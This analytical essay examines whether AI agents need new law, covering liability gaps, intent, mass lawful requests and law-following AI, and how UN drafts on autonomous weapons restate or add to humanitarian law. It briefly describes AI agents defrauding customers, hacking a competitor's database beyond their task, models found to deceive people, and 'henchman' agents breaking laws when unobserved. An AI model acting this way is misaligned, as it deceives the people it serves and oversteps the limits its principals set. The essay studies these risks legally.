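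Better drafting cannot prevent all of these problems. A lawmaker who bans vehicles from a park can define "vehicle" to include or exclude bicycles, but cannot decide whether the ban covers something nobody has imagined yet.

### Rules addressed to humans

Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that can deal with customers on its own, and the agent defrauds a customer. If a human employee had lied, the customer could have sued the employee for fraud, and often the employer too, because employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit at work. But the law does not treat the AI agent as a person who can commit fraud, so there is no employee's wrong for which the company could be liable. A negligence claim against the developer would also fail, because the duty of care covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole".

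Defenders of existing law reply that people and companies remain responsible for their machines. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that today's AI agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a 2025 California statute prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to identify a duty that the defendant broke.

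Courts could supply that duty. In 2023 New York's highest court upheld a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should recognize a broadly similar duty for developers, who make the agent rather than hire it. But existing categories may not fit developers well. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because agency law, which governs people who act through others, has no clear place for them.

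Restating that fraud law applies to AI would not settle who committed the fraud when an AI agent lies to a customer. A clause making the developer liable for the agent's lies would settle this, and would give the customer a claim where current law provides none. The duty to verify targets in war raises a similar question, because it falls on people who plan or decide on attacks.

### Intent and foresight

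Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to find out what a competitor charges, and the agent breaks into the competitor's database. The agent damages nothing, but the competitor has to pay for an investigation. The main US hacking statute generally covers only intentional access without authorization. The manager did not intend a break-in, and lawyers disagree about whether software can intend anything. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar intrusion and finds that tort law offers no remedy.

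Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that AI systems strain the doctrines of the guilty mind and the guilty act because they act independently but are not legal persons. But O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that juries already infer human intentions from conduct and circumstances, and that courts already attribute states of mind to corporations. For an AI agent, the evidence could include its instructions, its training and the reasoning it writes out before acting, although that reasoning may not show how the model reached its decision.

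Lawmakers could also drop the mental element. O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of deceptive business practice, the offense of making a false written statement to obtain property. Under their alternative, an AI agent would commit the offense if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This would be a new prohibition, which they suggest calling "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the offense that humans commit.

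Foreseeability is less of a problem than intent. Liability for negligence requires that the type of harm was foreseeable, and tests have already found that some advanced models deceive people, so a developer can hardly call fraud by an AI agent unforeseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) starts from the existing law on people who act together, and considers who controlled and authorized the agent, who relied on it, what was foreseeable and whether the agent departed from its task. A court could use these factors without a new statute, so clarifying existing law could help victims who need to prove foreseeability. But if an offense requires intent and no human had it, restating the offense would leave the prosecutor with nobody to charge.

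### Proving what happened inside the model

Some families have sued chatbot companies after a chatbot allegedly encouraged a user to commit suicide. To win a negligence claim, they have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Much of the evidence concerns how the company trained and tested the model, and many of the experts who could explain that evidence have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access.

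Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behavior could usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. In 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first such cases, and by January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle. But gathering evidence is expensive, so some victims will accept low settlements or never sue.

Courts dealt with hidden causes long before AI. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, a California judge observed that an injured person can seldom identify the cause of a defect. Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the kind of accident, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch criticizes scholars who assume that AI is so opaque and unpredictable that existing liability law must fail.

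Ramakrishnan would extend the old doctrine. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Either rule would make it easier for victims to get a remedy without changing the developer's duty. The EU's new product liability rules also ease the burden of proof in some cases. Victims can already sue for negligence, so merely repeating that negligence law covers AI would not help them prove their case.

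### Lawful acts at scale

In a hypothetical country, anyone can request government records for free. A campaigner spends $500 on an AI agent that writes 10,000 different requests. If each takes officials two hours to answer, the total is 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Every request is lawful, but together they can stop the office from answering anyone else.

Email had a similar problem in the 1990s. Lessig reported that a list of 10 million addresses cost $100, or a thousandth of a cent per address. At a profit of $20 per sale, five buyers would pay for the list. One unwanted advertisement had never been much of a problem, and the cost of postage had limited how many of them people sent.

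Easterbrook thought cheap copying might justify more spending on prosecution, but argued that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". This makes sense for copyright, because much of the copying was already illegal, but it doesn't help the records office, which has nobody to prosecute. *Does Technology Require New Law?* (Friedman, 2001) adds that technology can change the facts that justify a rule, as well as the cost of breaking or enforcing it. A free and unlimited right to request records is easier to justify when each request takes somebody an hour to write.

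If a public records law already lets officials refuse abusive requests, clarifying that this includes mass requests by AI might be enough. Otherwise, officials need a new limit, such as a fee or a cap, because restating the law would only confirm that the requests are allowed. Low-cost analysis of purchased personal data can cause a similar problem.

### Harm too large for compensation

Liability cannot compensate people who are killed, and it deters carelessness less effectively when the wrongdoer could not pay for all the harm. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a biological disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion ($1 trillion / 1,000), but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is $10 million ($10 billion / 1,000). Removing the risk would be worth up to $1 billion to society, but liability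 alone would justify the developer spending only $10 million to remove it.

Insurance could help, because insurers that charge more for risky conduct give developers a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that different AI harms should have different liability rules, and that the available insurance should inform how much liability is reasonable. But a trillion-dollar claim could bankrupt an insurer, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers do not seem to have improved security practices much in cybersecurity, which is arguably a similar field.

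Ramakrishnan defends negligence law against most alternatives, but he considers it inadequate here and in some ways perverse. A developer that investigates a danger may create evidence for future plaintiffs, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage research into risks that only the developer is well placed to study. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' precautions in advance.

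California and New York require large developers to adopt and publish safety plans. The plans must address, among other things, AI that acts without meaningful human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a human did them. The crimes come from existing law, but the duty to plan and publish is new. Restating old law could not have done this, because people already knew that causing a disaster is illegal, and the existing penalties would come only after the harm was done.

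### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when their users tell them to. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law when that is useful. A henchman would still obey many laws to keep its user out of trouble, but would have no reason to obey when nobody was likely to catch it.

Current models can read statutes themselves, whereas earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades. An agent that looks up the law before acting can pick up changes to it, while a rule written into its code stays the same until somebody updates it.

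The proposal takes the content of its rules from existing law. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws an agent should obey, but they give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. An agent that refused to hack a competitor would be following a prohibition that already applies to human employees.

The new part concerns who has duties and when. The AI agent would become a "legal actor", with duties of its own but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that software is only a tool by imagining a knife that could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade. They argue that it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds existing legal actors without full personhood, including in Spanish law, which makes treating AI agents as legal actors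 look less radical.

The law could also require anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent to ensure that it follows the law. For high-stakes uses, especially in government, an agent might have to pass a test before being deployed. These requirements would be additions under the strike-out test, because they could make someone liable for deploying a henchman that has not yet done anything illegal, which often breaks no existing law.

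The case for the proposal is strongest in government. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, so victims rely partly on human employees who refuse illegal orders out of conscience or fear of prison, and an AI agent may have neither. Few workshop participants disputed that liability would restrain governments' AI agents less than it restrains their human staff.

Even an agent that follows existing law could change the law's effects. People tolerate many laws partly because enforcement is incomplete, and automatic compliance could give rarely enforced privacy rules effects that legislators never intended. Developers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a statute's literal wording or its purpose, and how much legal risk it may take. O'Keefe and colleagues don't insist on perfect obedience, but existing law doesn't set a standard for how closely an agent must obey, so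 somebody would have to set one.

Desai (2026) argues that ordinary software engineering already addresses several worries about AI agents, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. In client-server design, for example, a program has to request data or services from another computer, which can refuse. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

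If law-following agents worked reliably, they would prevent many of the frauds and break-ins that existing liability rules handle badly. They could also make some lawsuits easier if courts treated seriously unlawful behavior by a model as a malfunction, as Ramakrishnan suggests. But they would not prevent harmful acts that are legal, such as sending 10,000 records requests.

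## What do the UN texts on autonomous weapons restate, and what do they add?

International humanitarian law (IHL) places its duties on people and states. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, so it takes over part of what people used to do. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in 2013 to discuss such weapons. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons, and its 128 parties decide by consensus.

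The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts produced 11 guiding principles in 2019, a series of drafts from 2024 to 2026, and a final report in September 2026. None is binding, so none changes legal duties by itself. One can still apply the strike-out test to a clause by supposing that states copied it into a treaty, then imagining the treaty without it.

### The guiding principles of 2019

The guiding principles mostly restate existing law. The first confirms that international humanitarian law applies to the development and use of autonomous weapons. Principle (e) repeats the duty in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.

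The group's 2019 report also contains a paragraph on risk, which Russia read aloud at the group's last session in 2026. Under this paragraph, people who design, develop, test or deploy autonomous weapons "must" consider the risk of civilian casualties and precautions to reduce it. They "should" consider other risks "as appropriate", such as losing control of the weapon or terrorists acquiring it. IHL already requires attackers to take precautions for civilians, but it has no general rule requiring a weapon's designer to plan for theft. Like the later drafts, the paragraph roughly uses "must" for what the law already requires and "should" for what is new.

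### Sorting the draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, contains the clauses the group had provisionally agreed on. The table sorts the main clauses from the viewpoint of a state party to Additional Protocol I.

| Clause | Verb | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons | "applies" | Restates |
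| No use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering | "is prohibited" | Restates |
| No attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons | "is prohibited" | Restates |
| No use if the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the effects | "is prohibited" | Specifies |
| Human judgement and control to ensure lawful use | "is needed" | Disputed |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | "should" | Specifies |
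| No significant change of mission by the system itself without human intervention | "should" | Specifies or adds |
| Use only against military objects and inside a defined perimeter | "should" | Adds |
| No making, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | "shall" | Mostly adds |
| Legal review of new autonomous weapons | "should" | Restates |
| Measures against bias in data, and against operators' excessive trust in machines | "should" | Specifies or adds |
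| Internal mechanisms to investigate incidents | "must" | Disputed |

The restating clauses cover the core of international humanitarian law. One names distinction, proportionality and precautions. Proportionality rules out attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Every state would still have these duties if the clause were removed. The draft also repeats the Martens clause and the principle that parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited choice of weapons.

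States disagreed even about restatements of existing law. The draft described IHL as "applicable regardless of the technology used". The United States objected that some rules do depend on technology, since the CCW's own protocols treat mines differently from incendiary weapons. Russia replied that the phrase only meant that IHL as a whole covers any technology. By then the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had removed the phrase. Both states agreed that IHL covers autonomous weapons and disagreed only about how the draft paraphrased it.

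The clause about effects is an example of specification. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks that use means of combat whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. The draft adds that the attacker must be able to anticipate the effects, which the old rule arguably implies, because nobody can deliberately limit an effect they do not foresee. Another clause lists ways to control the effects. For example, a commander might let a weapon search 10 square kilometers for 20 minutes instead of 1,000 square kilometers for two days. The draft sets no such numbers, so states would still have to work out what limits are enough.

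The clause on making and transferring weapons goes furthest beyond IHL. IHL has no settled general rule that forbids a state to build or keep a weapon merely because using it would be illegal, though treaties on particular weapons, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, ban possession as well as use. Under the draft, a state could breach its duty even if it never used the weapon. The clause allows states to keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures.

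Limiting the weapons to military objects inside a perimeter would also add to existing law, because IHL sometimes allows attacks on people and on ordinary objects that an enemy has put to military use. A state that followed this measure would give up some attacks that are now lawful.

### How "must" and "should" mark the difference

On 3 September 2026, the day before the talks ended, delegates went through a revised draft paragraph by paragraph. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that much of their disagreement was about verbs. The US delegate said his delegation had been reserving "must" for sentences it thought reflected a current legal obligation. He did not think the clause on internal mechanisms for dealing with incidents reflected one, so he suggested "need to" instead. Britain and South Korea agreed with him.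 Panama wanted to keep "must", while Russia preferred "are encouraged to".

Norway's delegate described a "should" paragraph as an encouragement, not an obligation. Switzerland pointed out that this helped those who wanted new measures, because the clauses on testing and understanding the weapons used only "should" and so could go beyond IHL.

The chair said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning's session. Russia disliked "it is prohibited" for a similar reason and proposed "must not be used". The chair and Norway thought Russia's wording would hardly change the meaning, but Norway and several other states wanted the text to keep an explicit prohibition because they hoped for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

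States tended to accept the firmer "must" where they believed they already had the duty, and "should" where a measure might be new, so the verbs are a useful but imperfect guide to what the text restates and what it adds.

Legal reviews of new weapons show why the guide is imperfect. The December draft used "should", although Article 36 already makes these reviews compulsory for parties to Additional Protocol I. The revised draft of 3 September used "must", but only in accordance with each state's obligations under applicable international law. The new wording would restate a duty for Switzerland, which belongs to the protocol. Türkiye is not a party, so a plain "must" would have given it a new duty. The qualifier prevents that, as Panama pointed out, so the clause requires nothing of a state that doesn't already have the duty. Türkiye still asked for the words "as appropriate" and for the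 removal of language taken from Article 36.

States also disagreed about whether and how to qualify the call for measures against bias. The revised draft called for them "as feasible", and Britain and Switzerland worried that this gave states more freedom than the earlier "as much as possible". The United States preferred to omit both phrases, and the chair provisionally removed "as feasible". Norway did not see why a mere encouragement needed a qualifier at all.

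### Türkiye's statement

Türkiye set out its interpretation on 4 September, shortly before the group's final evening session. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "must" was intended to reflect existing obligations. She named six paragraphs, including the one on legal reviews, and added that each applied to a state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. She said the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require a human to control a weapon directly and constantly.

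If Türkiye is right, every "must" in the report restates existing law. Türkiye also said that accepting the wording did not mean acknowledging it as settled customary law, so a lawyer who cites the report as evidence of custom can expect opponents to cite this statement. Nobody answered it before the chair suspended the meeting, but silence late on the last day is weak evidence that other delegations agreed.

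It is harder to tell whether the clause on human control restates the law or adds to it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists among the report's strengths its affirmation that human control and judgement are necessary for complying with international law. The clause clarifies the law if IHL already requires human control. Otherwise it would add a requirement, unless one accepts Türkiye's interpretation that it leaves states' duties unchanged. The group agreed on the wording without settling which of these is correct.

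### The two additions that the ICRC requested

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) supports the chair's July draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty. It also proposes two new provisions so that the text would "not merely restate the provisions of IHL".

One proposed rule would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. This is clearly new, because IHL allows attacks on enemy fighters and doesn't generally prohibit a weapon because its target triggers it. The ICRC's reasons rest partly on existing law, which protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon would not pose a significant risk of striking such people or civilians. To prevent those violations, the ban would also forbid some attacks that might have been lawful.

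The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. IHL also lets armies attack objects that have become military objectives through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that still had the bus on its list could hit it after it had stopped being a military objective. This is less of a risk with a tank, which is likely to remain one. The ICRC pointed out that earlier drafts had contained this restriction and cited the December clause on military objects.

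Both proposals turn a broad duty that depends on circumstances into a rule that is simpler and easier to check. But the rule also covers some harmless cases, such as an autonomous weapon that reliably recognized fighters in a place without civilians. States that think such weapons could reduce civilian harm therefore have a reason to oppose the ban. When the chair later summarized the adopted report, he mentioned neither provision.

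### What the group removed in September 2026

The July draft still contained the clause on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons. It called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and listed specific measures for human control. On the morning of 3 September, the chair removed the manufacturing clause in a revision that also dropped "explainable".

Negotiators deleted more of the text on the last day. The group's report was officially adopted on 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock, but the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. Human Rights Watch also says the two countries weakened widely supported provisions. The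 deletions differed considerably in substance.

The rule on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer was mostly new, and its removal was probably the largest loss of new content. The chair explained that some states would not accept "shall", while "should" might weaken existing obligations. His second reason makes sense for weapons that other treaties already ban, because states bound by those treaties are already obliged not to make them. Germany stated for the record that it still considered the subject an integral part of future negotiations.

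**Design and development.** The deleted language would have required states to take the prohibitions and other measures into account when designing weapons. Russia called it redundant. Pakistan thought the first guiding principle already covered development, but was willing to see it repeated. Brazil replied that no other paragraph ensured that designers would take the rules into account. Existing law partly supports both sides. Article 36 requires a legal review during development, but it doesn't specify how engineers should build a weapon. The clause would therefore have made an existing duty more specific for parties to the protocol and created a new duty for many other states.

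The December draft said states "should" ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". IHL contains no general duty to do this, although the Martens clause appeals to public conscience. The phrase was new but vague, and it was later deleted. Because the draft said only "should", deleting the phrase removed little that anyone could have enforced.

The words "predictability" and "reliability" do not appear in the main IHL rules on attacks, and Israel complained that it was unclear what precise standards the paragraph's terms would set. Türkiye argued that nobody could guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns. Pakistan answered that it was not asking for absolute predictability and would accept a qualifier. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with IHL, for instance when estimating civilian harm, without being able to predict a weapon's effects. Switzerland's point seems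 right, and it means that predictability spells out part of what the rules on proportionality and precautions already require. Those underlying duties remain. According to the chair, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report still requires that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects.

A speaker from Nottingham University had proposed defining traceability as recording and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability as understanding them under foreseeable conditions. IHL has no general rule that a weapon must keep such a record. But states do have to suppress violations, and Pakistan asked how they could hold anyone accountable without traceability. These requirements come close to new duties, much like the yearly comparison in the hiring example.

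IANS reports that a provision requiring humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack was removed. IHL requires targets to be verified, but states and lawyers disagree about whether a human has to do all of the verification. On most readings, requiring human review of every target would be a new rule. It would also rule out any weapon that chooses its own target after launch, because a system does not select a target autonomously if a human has already approved that particular target.

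Human Rights Watch reports that the final text narrowed its reference from all international law to international humanitarian law (IHL) alone. The chair summarized the standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be slightly broader. Either way, human rights law and the UN Charter still bind states. But the ICRC worries that police forces will acquire autonomous weapons that target people, and a text confined to armed conflict would not apply to them.

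Apart from the reference to international law, the deletions mainly removed specifications and proposed additions, and the core restatements survived. This fits the pattern of the verbs, since states that wanted no new duties could easily accept the old ones again. The deleted specifications may still have mattered legally. If an old duty already requires predictability, the deletion doesn't change that, but it leaves states without an agreed text that a lawyer could cite as proof.

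### How much the duty to verify targets already requires

The duty to verify targets shows how much a lawyer can derive from an old rule without new text. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, notes that this duty is also customary law and asks when an attacker has to meet it if the weapon picks the target.

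Sari explains his answer in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published shortly before the last session. He divides verification into four tasks:

1. gathering information about the possible target;
2. assessing whether that information is reliable;
3. deciding whether such a target is legally a military objective;
4. confirming that the particular object about to be hit is that target, which Sari calls individuation.

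When a human chooses a particular rocket launcher as the target, people can complete all four tasks before firing. An operator who sends an autonomous weapon to look for rocket launchers can complete only three in advance: deciding that launchers are military objectives, describing what one looks like, and setting how closely an object must match. The fourth task, confirming that the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a civilian vehicle, has to wait until after the weapon is launched, because nobody has found a launcher before then.

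Existing weapons already divide the work this way. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area and searches for radar signals. It compares them with a library of enemy air-defense signals and dives on a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Humans built the library and decided that those radars were military objectives. The weapon gathers information, assesses the match and singles out the radar it attacks. The SPICE-250, a guided weapon made by Rafael, recognizes targets by their appearance, so the machine does a larger share of the work.

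A hypothetical example shows why approving a category is not enough. Suppose an area contains 10 rocket launchers and 1,000 civilian trucks, and the weapon recognizes 90% of launchers but mistakes 1% of trucks for launchers. If it examines everything, it will flag 9 launchers and 10 trucks, so 10 of its 19 matches will be civilian. In an area with 10 launchers but only 100 trucks, the same weapon with the same settings will flag 9 launchers and 1 truck, so 90% of its matches will be correct. An operator who knows only how accurate the weapon is therefore cannot tell whether the next match is likely to be a launcher.

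Sari's evidence for individuation, the requirement to identify the specific target, is fairly strong. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", not to categories of objectives. The ICRC's 1958 draft rules required attackers to duly identify objectives as well as know that they belonged to a military category. Norway's military manual refers to locating "the right person", and the US manual requires attackers to confirm that the object of attack is the intended target.

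Sari then argues that the duty continues after the operator activates the weapon, and that the machine has to perform part of it. The proportionality assessment has the same problem, because nobody can weigh the harm to civilians around a target without knowing where the target is. He sees three ways to comply. The weapon can hand the decision back to a human, which slows it down. It can make the assessment itself, which he thinks current systems cannot do for proportionality. Or it can break off whenever an attack would raise a question it cannot handle. The third kind of weapon would have to abort any attack expected to harm civilians or their property, so it would be much less useful in a town than at sea.

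The ICRC reaches a different result from the same rule. On its view, humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Since they cannot intervene later, they must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. The ICRC therefore favours strict limits on targets, area and duration. Sari objects that it is not yet possible to single out individual attacks at activation, and that the ICRC itself expects attackers to keep checking information while an attack is under way. He argues that if a human had to make every legal determination beforehand, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

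The ICRC's position is more workable than this suggests if its limits are strict enough. In the invented example, if the area contains no trucks or anything else that resembles a launcher, every match is a launcher, and the operator can know this beforehand. The disagreement matters most where civilian and military objects are mixed, or where they may move during the search. In those cases, Sari's interpretation allows an attack if the machine can do its share of the checking well enough, while the ICRC's would usually forbid it.

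The December draft did not settle this question. It asked for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean either that a human must be responsible for the assessment or that a human must carry it out. Sari thinks only the first meaning is tenable and asked the group to make it clear. A sentence choosing one meaning would have clarified the draft and greatly affected which weapons armies could use.

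Sari treats predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as conditions for handing a verification task to a machine. An operator has to be able to anticipate how the system will perform the task and account afterwards for how it did. If Sari is right, the old duty already implies much of what the group deleted a few days later. But this is one scholar's interpretation, and a state that rejects it can now say that the group considered those words and deleted them.

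### The agreed description of these weapons

The report's main addition may be its description of an autonomous weapon, which is quoted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari. The description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can, without a human operator intervening, identify, select and engage a target and so cause loss of life.

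A description of autonomous weapons creates no duties by itself. It also makes little difference to the clauses that restate existing law, because IHL covers every weapon, autonomous or not. It would matter for any new duty that applied only to autonomous weapons, because it would determine who had to comply.

Sari doubts that the wording is clear enough for this. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which left out equipment that helps a weapon without being necessary to it. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The chair thought "operating together" conveyed the same meaning. Sari finds this questionable because modern forces link many sensors, computers and weapons in networks. The sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so it may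 not be possible to say in advance which pieces form the weapon system.

The description is even broader because it refers to what a system can do. On 4 September the chair recorded the understanding that only a system's capabilities matter, not its purpose or primary function. According to Sari, this could, read literally, include equipment that is not a weapon but might contribute to selecting a target.

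Sari had also advised the group to drop the word "identify", partly because humans and machines share the work of identification. He preferred "select and engage", the wording of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The group kept all three verbs, but it also kept an exclusion he supported, for cases in which humans have chosen the specific target. The chair explained that the exclusion extends to a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation that the attackers have identified. A weapon is still covered if humans have chosen only a category of target, such as all rocket launchers in an area.

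The uncertainty could affect the existing duty to review weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. If a sensor network counts as part of an autonomous weapon, a party to the protocol might have to review the network before adopting it. Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this. The description comes with a statement that it does not prejudice future understandings, so a state that wants to avoid such reviews can argue that the question remains open.

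## Have the weapons talks led towards new rules or put them off?

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 without adopting a binding rule on them. The September 2026 report mainly restates international humanitarian law, which is consistent with two opposite accounts of the talks. One is that states first had to agree on what the law already requires, and that new rules will later build on that agreement. The other is that the restatement gave opponents of a treaty something to sign instead.

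### The consensus rule and the changing mandates

The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. They then set up the Group of Governmental Experts at the Fifth Review Conference, one of the reviews of the treaty they hold about every five years (CCW, *Final report*, 2025). The group's mandate, its instruction on what to produce, has changed several times.

| Year of decision | Task |
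|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the subject informally |
| 2016 | Explore options and recommend some |
| 2021 | Work out possible measures, with the CCW's existing protocols as one example |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Each mandate asked for something more definite than the one before, but none told the group to negotiate a treaty. The 2023 mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be any formal text, binding or not, so states could draft one together while disagreeing about whether it would bind them. The mandate was also the group's first to run for three years. The parties wanted the work finished before the end of 2025 if possible, according to a Dutch briefing, Netherlands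 and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but it took until September 2026.

The CCW decides by consensus, so a state content with no decision can reject draft after draft, while states that want a result have to keep asking for less. Before the group's last session, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organization.

A serious argument for consensus is that it keeps the states with the most weapons involved. In 2003 the CCW's parties adopted a binding protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, and both Russia and the United States later joined it.

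### What the states want

Russia has long held that existing IHL is sufficient for autonomous weapons. The United States takes a similar position for more practical reasons. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), it argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that a non-binding text would be best because states could apply it without waiting for ratifications and revise it as technology and military practice changed. The US also argued in the paper that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

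The argument about revision has some merit, since a treaty's parties can take years to amend it, but a state can abandon a non-binding text as easily as it can revise it. The argument about ratification is weaker, because a government that supports a treaty can follow its rules before it enters into force.

In 2023 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Poland proposed draft articles containing prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" IHL. The group had a set of draft articles before it again in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The 2023 articles would have prohibited autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with IHL. Using such weapons is already illegal, so this mostly restates or specifies existing law, even though the sponsors called it a prohibition. But the proposal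 went further than Russia wanted and gave other states a list of prohibitions to build on.

Most states that have taken a position want a binding instrument. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By September 2026 Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 such countries. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for a binding instrument. Readiness to negotiate does not commit a state to any particular rule, however, and these states have not all endorsed the same prohibitions.

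Several US allies take a position in between or closer to Washington's. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. Japan said in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, and that states with advanced technology had to take part. If Russia, China and North Korea stayed out of a treaty, it would limit Japan's weapons but not theirs.

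### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow the September report. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Their proposal named no specific prohibitions and would have built on the September elements. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States asked for a five-year mandate, with a first draft of a non-binding text by the end of 2029.

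On Monday 16 November Russia objected to the agenda, and the parties never adopted one, or even the rules of procedure. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued in informal sessions to get around its veto. A year earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, delegates at the annual meeting had also struggled over observers and whether to meet informally.

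Support for a treaty was nevertheless broad. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then changed. Løvold favors a treaty and the sessions were closed, so his account of the drafts is probably more reliable than his account of anyone's motives.

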